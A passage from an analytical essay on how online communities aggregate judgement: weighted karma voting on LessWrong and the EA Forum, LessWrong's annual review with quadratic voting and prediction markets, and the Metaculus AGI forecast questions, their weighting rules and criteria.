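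The old EA Forum listed posts by date, so votes had little effect on a post's position. The new forum ranked posts by votes and age, and at the same time began giving some people stronger votes.

One commenter on the announcement feared that LessWrong's karma system was doing some subtle, unnoticed harm, and that a second forum would now suffer it too. If any voting system wrongly discourages 10% of good comments, two forums using the same system may discourage the same 10%, leaving no forum for those ideas. With two unrelated systems, only about 1% would fail on both (0.1 × 0.1). A member of CEA's team answered that sharing code made the project less likely to fail technically, but agreed that differences between the forums could be valuable for the reason the commenter gave. Another user doubted that the danger was new, since the community's discussions on Reddit and Facebook already used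 votes and likes.

### Groupthink or good judgement?

In the LessWrong post *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* (2021), Czynski angrily attacked the system as a catastrophe in progress. The argument concerned social proof, the tendency to believe something because other people seem to. Famous members already get a hearing for what they write. Stronger votes also let them raise the score of anything they approve of, and everyone knows that everyone else can see the result. Czynski compared this to a party game in which players score by guessing one another's answers. Asked to name insects, they write "spider" because they expect the others to, even though they may all know that a spider isn't an insect. Hiding the scores from oneself doesn't help, since other people still see them.

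Czynski proposed remedies ranging from sorting posts by unweighted votes to abolishing votes on comments and showing comments in random order. Ben Pace, who helped build the new site, disagreed. He said that new writers kept arriving, writing excellent posts and earning influence, and that he did not want most people on the internet to have an equal vote. He accepted that weighting votes was a bet that the culture was healthy when weighting began. He also pointed to the annual review, a later vote on which posts had lasting value, as a check on people who chased quick karma.

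Czynski saw almost nothing of value on LessWrong from the previous five years, while Pace saw a lot of insightful writing. Another commenter pointed out that weak posts would not prove that weighting was to blame, because equal votes might have selected weaker ones. Critics needed to show either that high-karma users had worse judgement than others or that they were drowning out valuable outsiders. Someone asked for examples of excellent posts by little-known writers with strangely low scores, which would have been the right evidence. Czynski's own example was the opposite, an overpraised post by a well-known member. Still, a commenter who claimed to have been the first to propose weighted voting on LessWrong now agreed that social proof was a big drawback, though perhaps not a decisive one.

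The EA Forum had much the same argument four years later, in April 2025, when a user named Henry Howard asked in *Poll* (2025) whether vote power should scale with karma. Howard worried that people with the dominant views would earn more karma, use it to reward those views, and discourage dissenters from posting. Among those who explained their answers, supporters of weighting outnumbered opponents. One opponent, Bob Jacobs, pointed out that people who hated the system would mostly have left already, so the poll was likely to favour it.

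Several supporters said they did not see the harm. Abraham Rowe would have expected years of weighted voting to leave more signs of an entrenched elite, and he still saw controversial posts change people's minds. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought the system selected well for quality and that the penalty for dissent was probably minor. Another supporter proposed checking whether the most upvoted posts matched the opinions of the highest-karma users, but doubted that those users had a common opinion. Habryka, for example, had some of the highest karma on the EA Forum and was one of CEA's sharpest critics. The test is reasonable, but disagreement among leading users is only partial protection, because they can disagree about CEA and still share assumptions that a newcomer would question.

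Knight Lee illustrated how the feedback could work, using two factions of 67 and 33 people who upvote only their own side. With equal votes, the larger faction's comments score about twice as high. If vote weight were proportional to karma, those higher scores would give the larger faction stronger votes, and the ratio would grow to four, then eight, then sixteen. Actual vote weights rise too slowly with karma for that, but Lee thought some feedback remained. He suggested basing a user's vote weight on how many different people had upvoted them, minus how many had downvoted them, so that an admirer with a strong vote would count no more than anyone else.

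Weighted voting also makes retaliatory downvoting more harmful. Jacobs said that after he argued against claims about race and intelligence, people downvoted his older posts as well, and he lost voting power. On a site with equal votes, the same downvotes would have lowered the score on his profile but not his voting power. The forum's rules forbid such retaliation, and its administrators can inspect votes if they suspect it. Jacobs replied that a few hostile votes at a time would escape notice.

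### Inflation and forceful voters

Because votes gain weight as people collect karma, the same readers produce higher scores over time. A post upvoted by a hundred people with 900 karma each gets 100 points. Once they each have 1,000, their upvotes give a similar post 200. An EA Forum critic complained that this favoured recent posts over older ones, but acknowledged that the forum's growing readership was also raising scores. Normal votes can only double in value, so any further inflation has to come mostly from strong votes or a larger audience. The critic's own strong vote was worth 5 points after fewer than a dozen posts.

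Nick Laing, who supported weighting in the 2025 poll, thought a range from 2 to 8 was too wide and suggested a maximum of 4 or 5. Michael Dickens said he would be more comfortable if vote power stopped growing at 1,000 karma. Others objected that karma was tied to time spent on the forum. One user was embarrassed to have about three and a half times the voting weight of the academic Jobst Heitzig only because Heitzig was too busy with his career to post much.

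When LessWrong introduced strong votes, a commenter objected that a rule that depends on self-restraint gives more influence to people without any. The developers refused to punish heavy use because they wanted people to vote without having to justify themselves. *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* proposed abolishing strong votes on the EA Forum or reducing them to twice the weight of a normal vote, arguing that the best posts would still attract the most voters.

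Voters who use strong votes sparingly do lose influence. Jason, a frequent EA Forum commenter with a strong vote worth 9 points, noted that someone with 100 karma could have more influence than he did just by using strong votes more often. Under the current vote weights, four strong votes from that person are worth 12 points, while four normal votes from Jason are worth 8. He also described a comment with nine normal upvotes worth 2 points each and three strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7. Its score is −6, and the forum might hide it, though three quarters of the voters approved. Jason suggested that, when deciding whether to hide something, the site should count at most a third of the votes on each side as strong. The downvotes would then be worth 9, 2 and 2, and the comment would score +5.

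People may use strong votes less than they could. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, a user whose strong vote was worth 10 points said they rarely used it on comments because it was so large next to ordinary comment scores of 0 to 10. Another user also cast fewer strong votes as those votes gained weight. The critic who had started the discussion held back too, but said this restraint would disappear if enough other people seemed to be abusing their strong votes. Three people's habits are weak evidence about thousands of voters, and the forums do not publish how often each group casts strong votes.

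### Protection from passing crowds

Habryka replied to the critic in the same discussion. He wrote that weighted voting was still messy but had probably helped LessWrong more than anything else he had worked on. On Reddit, the highest-scoring posts in a specialist section often have little to do with its subject, because they reached Reddit's main page and drew votes from people who had never visited the section before. When all votes count equally, an influx of such visitors can decide what a community seems to value. Weighting votes gives regular readers more influence and keeps the meaning of a score of 50 roughly the same from month to month.

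This is a good reason for some weighting, and a fair reply to critics who think equal votes would represent the community. But the existing weights may not be enough for a very large crowd. Regulars with 10,000 karma would need only four strong downvotes to cancel the upvotes of 30 visitors who opened accounts to vote on a post, but 34 to cancel those of 300. Moderators have to deal with groups much larger than 30, whatever the weights.

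Toby Tremlett made a related defence of weighted voting in the EA Forum poll. He thought it helped keep moderation manageable, and he usually agreed when voters pushed a post below zero. A commenter called titotal replied that volunteers moderated a Reddit forum on Microsoft Excel that was about three times as active as the EA Forum. But an Excel forum rarely has to deal with a scandal. Jason gave the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor, as an example of an event that would test any voting system.

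### EigenKarma

In February 2023 a group of volunteers called Alignment Ecosystem Development proposed a different defence against crowds. *EigenKarma* describes their system, which used the same mathematics as Habryka's PageRank idea but calculated trust separately for each reader and gave nobody a public total. If Ann upvotes Bob, she trusts Bob a little. If Bob has upvoted Cat, Ann trusts Cat too, but less. A post with a million upvotes from strangers would not reach Ann's feed unless some of those strangers were connected to people she trusted. The volunteers expected AI-run accounts to flood websites, and under their system those accounts' votes would carry no weight for anyone who had not chosen to trust them.

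They built a version for the chat service Discord and tested it with a few groups, including the AI safety organisation Apart Research. Readers soon raised three objections. Somebody could open a blank account, upvote one person, and see roughly whom that person trusted. New writers, whom nobody trusted yet, would struggle to reach anyone. People would also no longer know what their community as a whole was paying attention to. A supporter replied that a forum could show everyone the scores calculated from its moderators' network. That would restore a common ranking, but it would again give the people in charge the most say over it.

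The lead developer asked for $75,000 to work on EigenKarma full-time for a year. A contributor later described the project as basically abandoned and said they had not got around to improving it.

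## From 2019: a yearly vote on which posts last

A LessWrong post collects most of its karma while it is new and near the top of the front page. In late 2019 the site's team added a later vote to correct first impressions. Every winter, members vote on which posts from an earlier year, all at least 12 months old, have proved most valuable. The site features the top 50, and for the first three years the team also printed selections as books. LessWrong's operators describe the annual review as "kind of like our site's peer review process".

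Raymond Arnold, the developer who explained strong votes in 2018, wrote as Raemon in *The 2023 LessWrong Review* (2024) that the resulting list would help occasional readers keep up and encourage people to write things of lasting use. He cared more that, as a side effect, two months of arguing over old posts might get members to work out together how their ideas fit. His colleague RobertM was more sceptical of the exercise but gave a blunter reason for it in *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025). He argued that mathematicians can check proofs and physicists can repeat experiments, but most arguments on LessWrong have no such test. Even when members can easily repeat a machine-learning experiment, it is unclear how much the result bears on whether AI will kill everyone.

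### From thousands of posts to fifty

For the first two weeks members cast preliminary votes, and any post with two positive votes goes forward. They spend the next month writing reviews, comments that assess a post in hindsight. Posts with at least one review enter a two-week final vote. Ben Pace reported in *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024) that of the 5,330 posts published in 2022, 579 were in the nomination phase, 363 went forward and 168 reached the final. So 195 posts dropped out because nobody reviewed them. The team encourages reviews by offering prizes, and that year it gave $50 to $200 to 31 of the 227 reviews.

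Under this rule, even a critical review would let an unreviewed post into the final, so someone who thinks the post is bad can help keep it out by staying silent. A commenter on RobertM's post suggested that reviews marked as critical should not count towards entry.

At first only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote. Of the 430 who qualified, 59 voted, according to the results of the *2018 Review* (2020). The team later let anyone with an account about two years old vote, but counted the votes of users with 1,000 karma three times as heavily. When it compared different ways of counting in the second year, it found no major differences in the top ten or the top 50.

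Since the vote on 2023's posts, the software has multiplied each review vote by the voter's strong-vote weight. A 9, the largest vote, counts for 81 from a user with 10,000 karma and for 9 from someone with hardly any. Pace had defended weighted karma partly by pointing to the review as a check on people who chase quick approval, but users with the most karma now also have the most influence over the review. Readers cannot recalculate the ranking because the team publishes only the unweighted votes, to protect voters' anonymity.

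### Paying for votes in points

Pace chose the voting method in *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* (2019). Each voter has 500 points to spend. The first unit of vote strength on a post costs 1 point, the second costs 2 more, the third 3 more, and so on, so a vote of strength n costs

1 + 2 + … + n = (n² + n) / 2.

Voters now choose from three sizes of vote, positive or negative, and a negative vote costs the same as a positive one:

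| Vote | Meaning if positive | Cost in points | Votes that 500 points buy | Their total strength |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | good | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | quite important | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| 9 | extremely important | 45 | 11 | 99 |

A voter can spend more than 500 points, but the software then shrinks all their votes. According to the rules for the *2020 Review* (2022), it divides the points spent on each vote by the ratio of the voter's total to 500, then converts the result back into a vote strength. For example, someone who gives twenty posts a 9, at 45 points each, spends 900 points. The software reduces each vote to 25 points, which gives a strength of about 6.6.

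Each extra vote for a post takes more points than the last, so that people reveal how much they care. If every vote took the same number of points, voters would put all their points on their favourite post. Lalley and Weyl (2018) explain in *Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic cost makes the points needed for one more vote rise in proportion to the votes already bought. A person who values extra votes for post A twice as highly as extra votes for post B will therefore buy about twice as many for A.

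Their argument assumes that people value votes in proportion to how much they value changing the outcome. A commenter on Pace's proposal pointed out that this assumption fails when the list has a cutoff. Once a post is certain to make the list, further votes for it are wasted, so its admirers may use their points elsewhere and rely on other people to vote for it. If too many do this, a favourite can end up much lower than it should. To discourage strategic voting, the team did not keep updating the results of the nomination vote on 2024's posts, though *Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 review* (2026) gave one snapshot to attract reviewers.

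Another complaint is that 500 points is too many. Someone who has read only 20 of the posts and thinks they are all good will spend 20 points, while a member who has read everything can spend all 500.

### AI posts against everything else

Small votes use fewer points for their strength than large ones, so a voter can favour a whole subject. Suppose half of the 168 finalists of 2022 were about AI. Ann uses 495 points to give votes of 9 to her eleven favourite AI posts. Bob uses only 168 points to give every AI post +1 and every other post −1, which moves all 84 AI posts up by 2 relative to the other 84. He can use his remaining points to raise his votes on 36 of the AI posts from 1 to 4.

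If twenty people take Bob's first step, and all votes have equal weight, they open a gap of 40 points. A post on another subject would need five extra votes of 9 to close it. Twenty people who prefer the other subjects could do the reverse. During the vote on 2022's posts, a commenter raised this problem, worrying that AI would swamp everything else. The commenter often felt unable to judge the technical AI posts, and wanted separate rankings so that nobody would have a reason to vote down a subject they didn't read.

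One participant in the *2020 Review* wanted to abolish the −1 vote. With 122 finalists that year, giving every post a −1 used 122 points, about a quarter of the budget. If the smallest negative vote were −3, voting against every post would use 732. A bug in an early review had let people cast −1 votes without using any points. A commenter on *Do you want quadratic voting in the final voting phase* (2022) replied that negative votes that use few points are useful if the aim is to find posts that many people like a little, and harmful only if the aim is to reward posts that divide people.

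A specialist in voting methods warned Pace in 2019 that quadratic voting was no better than other systems at resisting organised factions, and possibly worse. The specialist still thought LessWrong was a nearly ideal place to try it, because it had few factions. AI has since come to dominate the site, which gives voters an obvious way to split into factions.

It is unclear how many people vote like Bob. One commenter vaguely remembered some members saying they gave out a lot of −1s, which would explain why almost every post had a few negative votes. But 161 of the 168 finalists from 2022 finished above zero, so nobody pushed a whole category below zero. The team has kept a single vote but reduced its effect on readers by sorting the winners into six groups, two of them for AI.

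### Which posts won

The top five posts from 2022 were all about AI:

1. *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky
2. *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, also by Yudkowsky
3. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to the first by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano
4. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, by Katja Grace
5. *Reward is not the optimization target*, by Alex Turner

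The sixth and seventh were about AI too. Arnold published the next year's results in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025), and RobertM published the newest in *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026). The shares of AI posts below are approximate because they are based on titles for the first two years and on LessWrong's summaries of 49 winners for the third.

| Year of posts | Published | Nominated | Reviewed, with a positive total | First place | Winners about AI |
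|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 2022 | 5,330 | 579 | 161 | *AGI Ruin* | 30 of 50 |
| 2023 | 6,264 | 662 | 209 | *AI Control* | 27 of 50 |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 671 | 196 | *On green* | 21 of 49 |

AI's share fell from 60% to about 43%, though counting a few borderline posts differently could change either figure by several points. One borderline post is *On green*, an essay in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people working on AI safety have too little respect for nature and for whatever already exists. Carlsmith had six posts in the top 50.

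The team changed the vote weights between the first and second of these reviews, and the share also depends on what people wrote each year, so the fall does not necessarily mean that members had turned against AI posts. A better comparison is between the top 50 and the lower-ranked posts in the same final. In the votes on 2022 and 2023, roughly 40% of those lower-ranked posts were about AI, a smaller share than in the top 50, so AI posts did better than the rest in both years. Bloc voting could produce that result, but the AI posts may have been better, or more interesting to voters.

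Only 408 people voted in the 2023 review and 363 in the 2024 review. Of those 363, only 135 cast six or more votes. A minority of keen readers therefore had most of the influence over the lower rankings, where few people had read every post.

### Karma and links

High karma does not guarantee a place in the top 50. By one count, 364 posts from 2024 had at least 100 karma, so even if all 50 winners came from that group, about six in seven of them would miss out. As of June 2026, an April Fools' joke called *Introducing Open Asteroid Impact* had 356 points in the list of 2024's posts by karma on GreaterWrong, an independently run site for reading LessWrong. Carlsmith's *On green*, which won the review, had no more than 338. The joke is not among the 49 winners that LessWrong has summarised. Karma and the review also agree on many posts. Two posts near the joke on the karma list, one on unspoken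 assumptions and one about catching dysentery in a medical trial, both made the top 50.

The order also changes over the reviewing month. After the nominations for 2022, the highest post not about AI was *Epistemic Legibility*, in eighth place. It finished sixteenth. In the review of 2024's posts, one by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt led the nomination vote, and one by Carlsmith came second. Some of the changes in order may come from people reading the reviews, and some from different people voting.

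Links from later posts are another measure, independent of the yearly vote. In December 2023, during the review of 2022's posts, Arnold published a ranking by "pingbacks", the number of other posts linking to each one. A link is some evidence that a writer found a post worth discussing, and discussing a post takes more effort than upvoting it. But writers also link to posts they think are wrong. Besides Christiano's reply, the finalists from 2022 included *On A List of Lethalities* and a collection of opinions from DeepMind's alignment team on the arguments in *AGI Ruin*. A link in any of these would raise Yudkowsky's count, whether or not the writer agreed with him. Link counts are therefore better evidence that a post prompted debate than that it persuaded people.

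### Betting on the next review

Because the review waits a year, authors get no early signal of whether their work will last. In February 2024 the team tried using prediction markets to provide one. When a post reaches 100 karma, a bot opens a market on Manifold, a play-money site, about whether the post will make the top 50 of its year's review. If the market probability is above 50%, LessWrong shows the post's karma in gold. The announcement, *New LessWrong review winner UI* (2024), came with its own market, whose description expressed the hope that the review was better than karma at judging enduring value and that accurate markets could improve incentives today.

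The bot starts every market at 14%, close to the 13.7% of such posts that could win (50 of 364). The starting price doesn't depend on the post's content, and in 2025 a LessWrong user explained how to profit from this. Many of the markets had no human traders, so an obituary stood at the same 14% as a major essay. A share that pays 100 mana if the post loses cost about 86. The user was 99% sure some posts would lose, which gave an expected profit of 13 mana a share. In practice the return was nearer 10 mana for every 100 risked, so one wrong bet would cancel the profit from ten right ones of the same size.

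The trader looked for posts that people had upvoted for reasons that would not last, such as appeals for money, jokes, announcements and condolences. None of the nine examples in the post is among the 49 winners that LessWrong has summarised. This is only weak evidence for the trader's approach, because nine posts with independent 14% chances of winning would all lose about a quarter of the time (0.86⁹ ≈ 0.26).

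Trading has remained thin. In *Will "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" make the top fifty*, the price reached 24% with 10 mana traded in total. Accrue's June 2026 listing, *Markets by Less Wrong*, includes markets on posts from 2025 and 2026 with only seven and nine traders. One person's small bet can therefore move a price a long way, and a price still at 14% may mean only that nobody has looked.

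### Lasting approval and truth

Even a perfectly accurate market would only forecast how LessWrong's members will vote. The review is a reasonable test of whether those members still value a post after the excitement has passed, but a much weaker test of whether the post is true. Members put both *AGI Ruin* and Christiano's reply in the top three, although the two disagree on important points. When the results page got its new design, a commenter observed that voters also care about originality and depth, and often think highly of posts that are "big if true". During the planning of the first review, another member tried scoring posts separately for importance and for quality of reasoning, and almost always gave a post the same score on both.

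A commenter on RobertM's post proposed an "anti-review" to find widely loved posts that had turned out to be false or badly confused. The commenter argued that the existing process doesn't try to prove anything wrong. Someone replied that a list of popular posts that failed in the review would serve the same purpose. That list would include some discredited ideas, but it would also include every obituary and fundraising appeal, and it would miss any false idea that members still believed.

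The team's own remedy is to show any critical review with at least 10 karma beside the winning post wherever the site features that post. Readers who come across *AI Control*, the winner for 2023, also see alignment researcher John Wentworth's objection to that line of research.

Pace recognised in 2019 that many members cannot tell good alignment research from bad. He trusted them to vote sensibly anyway, partly because they could learn from the judgement of researchers such as Christiano. Doing so is reasonable for each voter, but if a hundred people follow the same three researchers, their votes add little information to those three opinions.

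The ballot also leaves out researchers who don't use LessWrong, and some of the work they would find useful. The trader who bet against the 14% markets thought a list of 45 interpretability project ideas from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, was good for the right reader but had no chance of winning. Since the review of 2023's posts, members have been able to import and nominate papers and essays published elsewhere, but the voters are still LessWrong members.

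## From 2020: a public forecast of when AGI will arrive

Two forecasts of when AGI will arrive have been open on Metaculus since 2020, and they stay open until somebody builds it. In January, Anthony (2020) used *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* to ask the site's users for the date of a fairly modest kind of AGI. In August, Metaculus (2020) set a harder standard in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. By mid-2026, about 1,800 people had answered the first question and about 1,900 the second.

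### From many forecasts to one date

On a date question, each forecaster draws a curve showing how likely the event is at different times. According to Metaculus, the site keeps only the latest curve from each person and numbers them from the oldest, 1, to the newest, N. It gives curve number n a weight proportional to

e^√n.

The site then adds the weighted curves together and publishes the median, the date by which the combined curve gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. It also publishes the dates for 25% and 75%.

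Suppose, to keep things simple, that five people each name a single year:

| Order of forecast | Year | Weight (e^√n) | Share of total weight |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (oldest) | 2060 | 2.72 | 9% |
| 2 | 2050 | 4.11 | 14% |
| 3 | 2045 | 5.65 | 19% |
| 4 | 2035 | 7.39 | 25% |
| 5 (newest) | 2032 | 9.36 | 32% |

The ordinary median is 2045, because two people chose earlier years and two chose later ones. The weighted median is the year at which the shares of weight, added up from the earliest forecast, pass 50%. The forecast of 2032 has 32% of the weight, and adding the forecast of 2035 brings the total to 57%, so the community prediction is 2035. It is ten years earlier than the ordinary median only because more recent forecasts get more weight.

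The effect is larger on a popular question. Metaculus chose the weights so that about √N people need to forecast or update to change the result substantially. With 1,900 current forecasts, that is about 44 people. The newest 44 forecasts would carry 41% of the total weight, and the newest 60 would carry just over half.

This keeps 2020 opinions from holding back the current figure. Metaculus also withdraws stale forecasts automatically after a tenth of a question's lifetime, unless the forecaster renews them or changes the setting. But the AGI questions don't close until about 2200, so a tenth of their lifetime is 18 years.

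### What has to happen

The weak question requires a single system that can do four things, all of which a typical graduate could manage:

- **Conversation.** It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver prize in the Loebner contest, where judges try to tell chatbots from people.
- **Common sense.** It scores at least 90% on a Winograd schema test. These tests use sentences such as "The mug didn't fit in the box because it was too wide", and the system has to work out whether "it" means the mug or the box.
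- **Mathematics.** It matches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- **A video game.** It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and ordinary controls, and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

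The system must also be unified enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it is doing in the game, so four specialised programs accessed through one menu would not qualify.

The general question also has four conditions. The thresholds for the exam and coding tests below come from a LessWrong post copied by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site:

- **Conversation.** The system passes a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it and can send text, images and audio.
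- **Robotics.** Given suitable hardware and written instructions, it assembles a detailed model car, or something equally difficult.
- **Knowledge.** On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it scores at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average.
- **Programming.** It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of coding tasks, at the first attempt.

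A public demonstration would settle the general question, as would a credible statement from the developers that their system can do all of this. The question's author and two AI experts could also decide it by majority vote.

Neither question had resolved by October 2026, but their meaning has changed a little. APPS came out in 2021, so the programming condition must have been added to the general question after it opened in August 2020. Metaculus administrators also clarified that the Loebner condition means a test by reasonably well-informed judges who are trying to catch the machine out, because judges in past contests had asked the chatbots Winograd questions. The medians from 2020 and 2026 are therefore for slightly different events.

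### How the dates moved

| When | Median, weakly general | Median, general |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2050 | about 2070 |
| About 2023 | January 2026 | 2031 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The starting points are rough. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the weak forecast had moved about 25 years earlier since early 2020, but the summary above the article gave the same shift over only a year. The figure of 2070 comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND.

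In the spring of 2022, the weak median moved about a decade earlier within two months. People who discussed the change cited several new models. Between late March and early April, DeepMind published Chinchilla, a language model that beat much larger ones because it was trained on more text; Google published PaLM, a very large language model that could explain jokes; and OpenAI published DALL-E 2, which made pictures from written descriptions. In May, DeepMind published Gato, a single network that played Atari games, captioned images and controlled a robot arm. Gato was directly relevant because the forecasting question requires one system to handle both language and a video game, though it was not especially good at most of its tasks. The timing fits this explanation, but it doesn't show how much forecasters were reacting to the models and how much to one another.

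Most of the long fall in the medians had happened by 2023. Since then, the general median has moved back and forth between 2030 and 2033, and the weak median in July 2026 was a date more than a year and a half later than in about 2023. The general median still got closer as time passed, from about eight years away in 2023 to a little over four in July 2026. Metaculus showed exactly the same dates in October as in July, so the October listing may not include forecasts made after July.

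Two of the weak question's medians have passed. One was the January 2026 date in *The Decoder*. The other was 18 October 2025, quoted by the creator of the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* One trader in that market bet on "no" because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. By 18 October 2025, the median had moved to 17 October 2027. A median leaves a 50% chance that the event comes later, and the two dates came from largely the same forecasts, so these misses don't discredit the forecasters. But they do show that people were wrong to read the medians as schedules.

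### Headlines, urgency and averages

*The Decoder* promised "human-like AI by 2026" in its headline, leaving out the word "weakly" and the even chance of a later date. The article did mention that the forecasters expected a more powerful version in 2031. Someone who read only the headline would probably have imagined a machine that could do a person's job, rather than one that could pass a maths exam and finish an old video game.

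Some writers borrowed Metaculus's criteria for AGI as well as its forecast dates. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, an explainer for newcomers to AI safety, presents both sets of Metaculus conditions as possible answers to its title. It uses conditions first written to settle a forecast as a working definition of AGI.

Forecasts also served as evidence that little time was left. Sarma and colleagues report that central estimates have moved from the middle of the century towards the 2030s, and recommend that governments prepare contingency plans for AGI in the near term. They advise planners to prepare for a range of futures rather than a single date, and to choose signs that would make them reconsider, such as AI systems finishing software projects that take several weeks. This is a better use of the forecast than *The Decoder*'s headline, because the plan would still make sense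 if the median were wrong by ten years.

In 2024 an EA Forum user cited the Metaculus forecast to argue for calm, shortly after Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay predicting AGI by about 2027. The user treated the site's median as the view of enthusiasts and considered it unreasonably early, but remarked that even people on Metaculus thought Aschenbrenner had lost touch with reality. Another user objected that this relied on the reactions of one or two Metaculus commenters, who might not agree with the median anyway.

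In a review of published timelines, Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI, gave Metaculus a weight of 0.23 among the forecasts that relied on judgement. It gave more weight to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, and less to each of Holden Karnofsky, the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the surveys run by AI Impacts. If each forecast had been a single date and Epoch had taken their weighted average, a ten-year move on Metaculus would have shifted the result by 2.3 years. Because the weights are explicit, a reader who trusts Metaculus less can lower its weight and recalculate.

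### Do the criteria describe AGI?

Many critics think the questions miss what people mean by AGI, and they are probably right, but the questions can be wrong in both directions. A system could meet the conditions and still be unable to replace an office worker, because nearly all the tasks are short and most jobs require people to keep track of a project for weeks. One critic imagined a developer training an existing language model further on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The model would count as unified because the same network would handle every task, but it might be harmless and worse than before at everything else.

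A far more capable system could also fail. If a judge asks how to make a chemical weapon, an ordinary chatbot will refuse and explain why, which reveals that it is a machine. To pass, a system would have to pretend to be human, and few companies have much reason to build one that does. Companies also rarely disclose how many SAT exams were in their training data. An AI that could do all office work but couldn't control a robot would not count under the general question.

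*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the weak question's four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who notices a weakness can keep probing it, while an exam stays the same whatever the system answers. Others put more weight on the video game. One user who defended the question thought that without *Montezuma's Revenge* it would describe something far from AGI, because the game tests whether a system can learn something unfamiliar in a limited time.

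Metaculus forecasters are used to checking how a question's wording differs from its intent, so some surely predict when the exact conditions will be met. Others may read the title and answer with their own idea of AGI. Nobody knows how many people do each, and the site averages all their forecasts. A poorly worded question can still produce a good forecast if everyone interprets it the same way, but here the median may lie between the answers to two different questions.

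### The gap between weak and general

At one time the median forecast was 2027 on the weak question and 2038 on the general one. A reader wondered why the two were 11 years apart when forecasters on the same site expected superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, about ten months after the first AGI. Several people had already pointed out the inconsistency.

The gap between the weak and general medians has narrowed, but in July 2026 it was still 38 months. The median on a related question put superintelligence 28 months after weak AGI, around January 2030. Together, the three medians imply that superintelligence will arrive ten months before a system that can pass the general question's tests.

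These forecasts can be partly reconciled. The general AI question requires a robot to assemble a model car, and robotics has often lagged behind language. According to Longterm Wiki's summary from the time of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, those models were closest to meeting the language and reasoning conditions and much further from meeting the robotic one. A superintelligent system that only answered questions could therefore come first. Also, medians don't add up like single dates. Only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,900 for general AI, and its middle range ran from 8 months to almost ten years. But robotics could explain a gap only for forecasters who had the model car in mind, and some were probably answering each question on its own.

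### Who forecasts, and how well

Metaculus forecasters stake nothing, so they cannot put more behind a prediction they feel sure of. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a complaint that a random person with no knowledge of a subject counts as much as an expert, and responds that using a median limits the damage. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* found that the whole crowd usually did better on yes-or-no questions than small groups of its most accurate members. A commenter replied that these groups still came from a pool of unpaid volunteers, and that the real alternative might be five excellent forecasters paid $200 an hour.

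These replies address forecasters' ignorance but not a bias they share, which taking the median cannot correct. People who volunteer to forecast AGI's arrival are likely to find the subject exciting or frightening, and many may lean the same way. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. That is well over a decade later than Metaculus' general median, but the survey set a higher bar, so the difference need not come from who chose to forecast. Researchers are not a reliable standard either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, though they were closer than the general public.

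Metaculus' good record comes mostly from short-range questions, and its record on AI is worse. An EA Forum user calculated Brier scores, on which lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% gets 0.25, for questions that had resolved:

| Time before the answer was known | All questions | AI questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.127 (777 questions) | 0.240 (21) |
| 1 year | 0.145 (334) | 0.254 (13) |
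| 3 years | 0.133 (57) | 0.292 (1) |
| 5 years | 0.278 (8) | – |

On AI questions, community predictions made a year ahead did slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Thirteen questions are too few to prove that forecasters had no skill, but the result gives no reason for confidence in forecasts about 2030. The Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good records, did much better on the same 13 questions, scoring 0.107. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only a tiny difference across all subjects, 0.122 against 0.127. Some forecasters therefore seem to have known more about AI than the median reflected. Metaculus stopped offering the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024.

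Some critics conclude that the AGI dates are worthless. One wrote that nobody had shown crowds could forecast this far ahead for an event with no precedent. A defender answered that on topics they knew little about, they would trust Metaculus over a Twitter feed or a newspaper column. The critic replied that if all three are noise, none deserves any trust. The defender's better argument was that the arrival of AGI is not pure chance. Some people in the San Francisco Bay Area were already discussing around 2019 whether predicting text might lead to general intelligence, and the next few years of progress surprised them less than it surprised most people, so careful study can evidently help. But the foresight of some individuals doesn't show that the median forecast of 1,900 people is reliable, and the defender accepted that people should not simply defer to it.

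### Copying

Metaculus encourages users to explain their forecasts and describes the comments as a feedback loop that helps people learn from one another and improve their estimates. The loop could just as easily spread a mistake through the same kind of information cascade that LessWrong users suspected in karma votes.

The site hides the community prediction when a question opens so that the earliest forecasts don't anchor later ones, and users can choose to keep it hidden. The delay helps on a question that lasts a few months, but on the AGI questions, everyone who has joined since early 2020 could look up the current community prediction before making their own.

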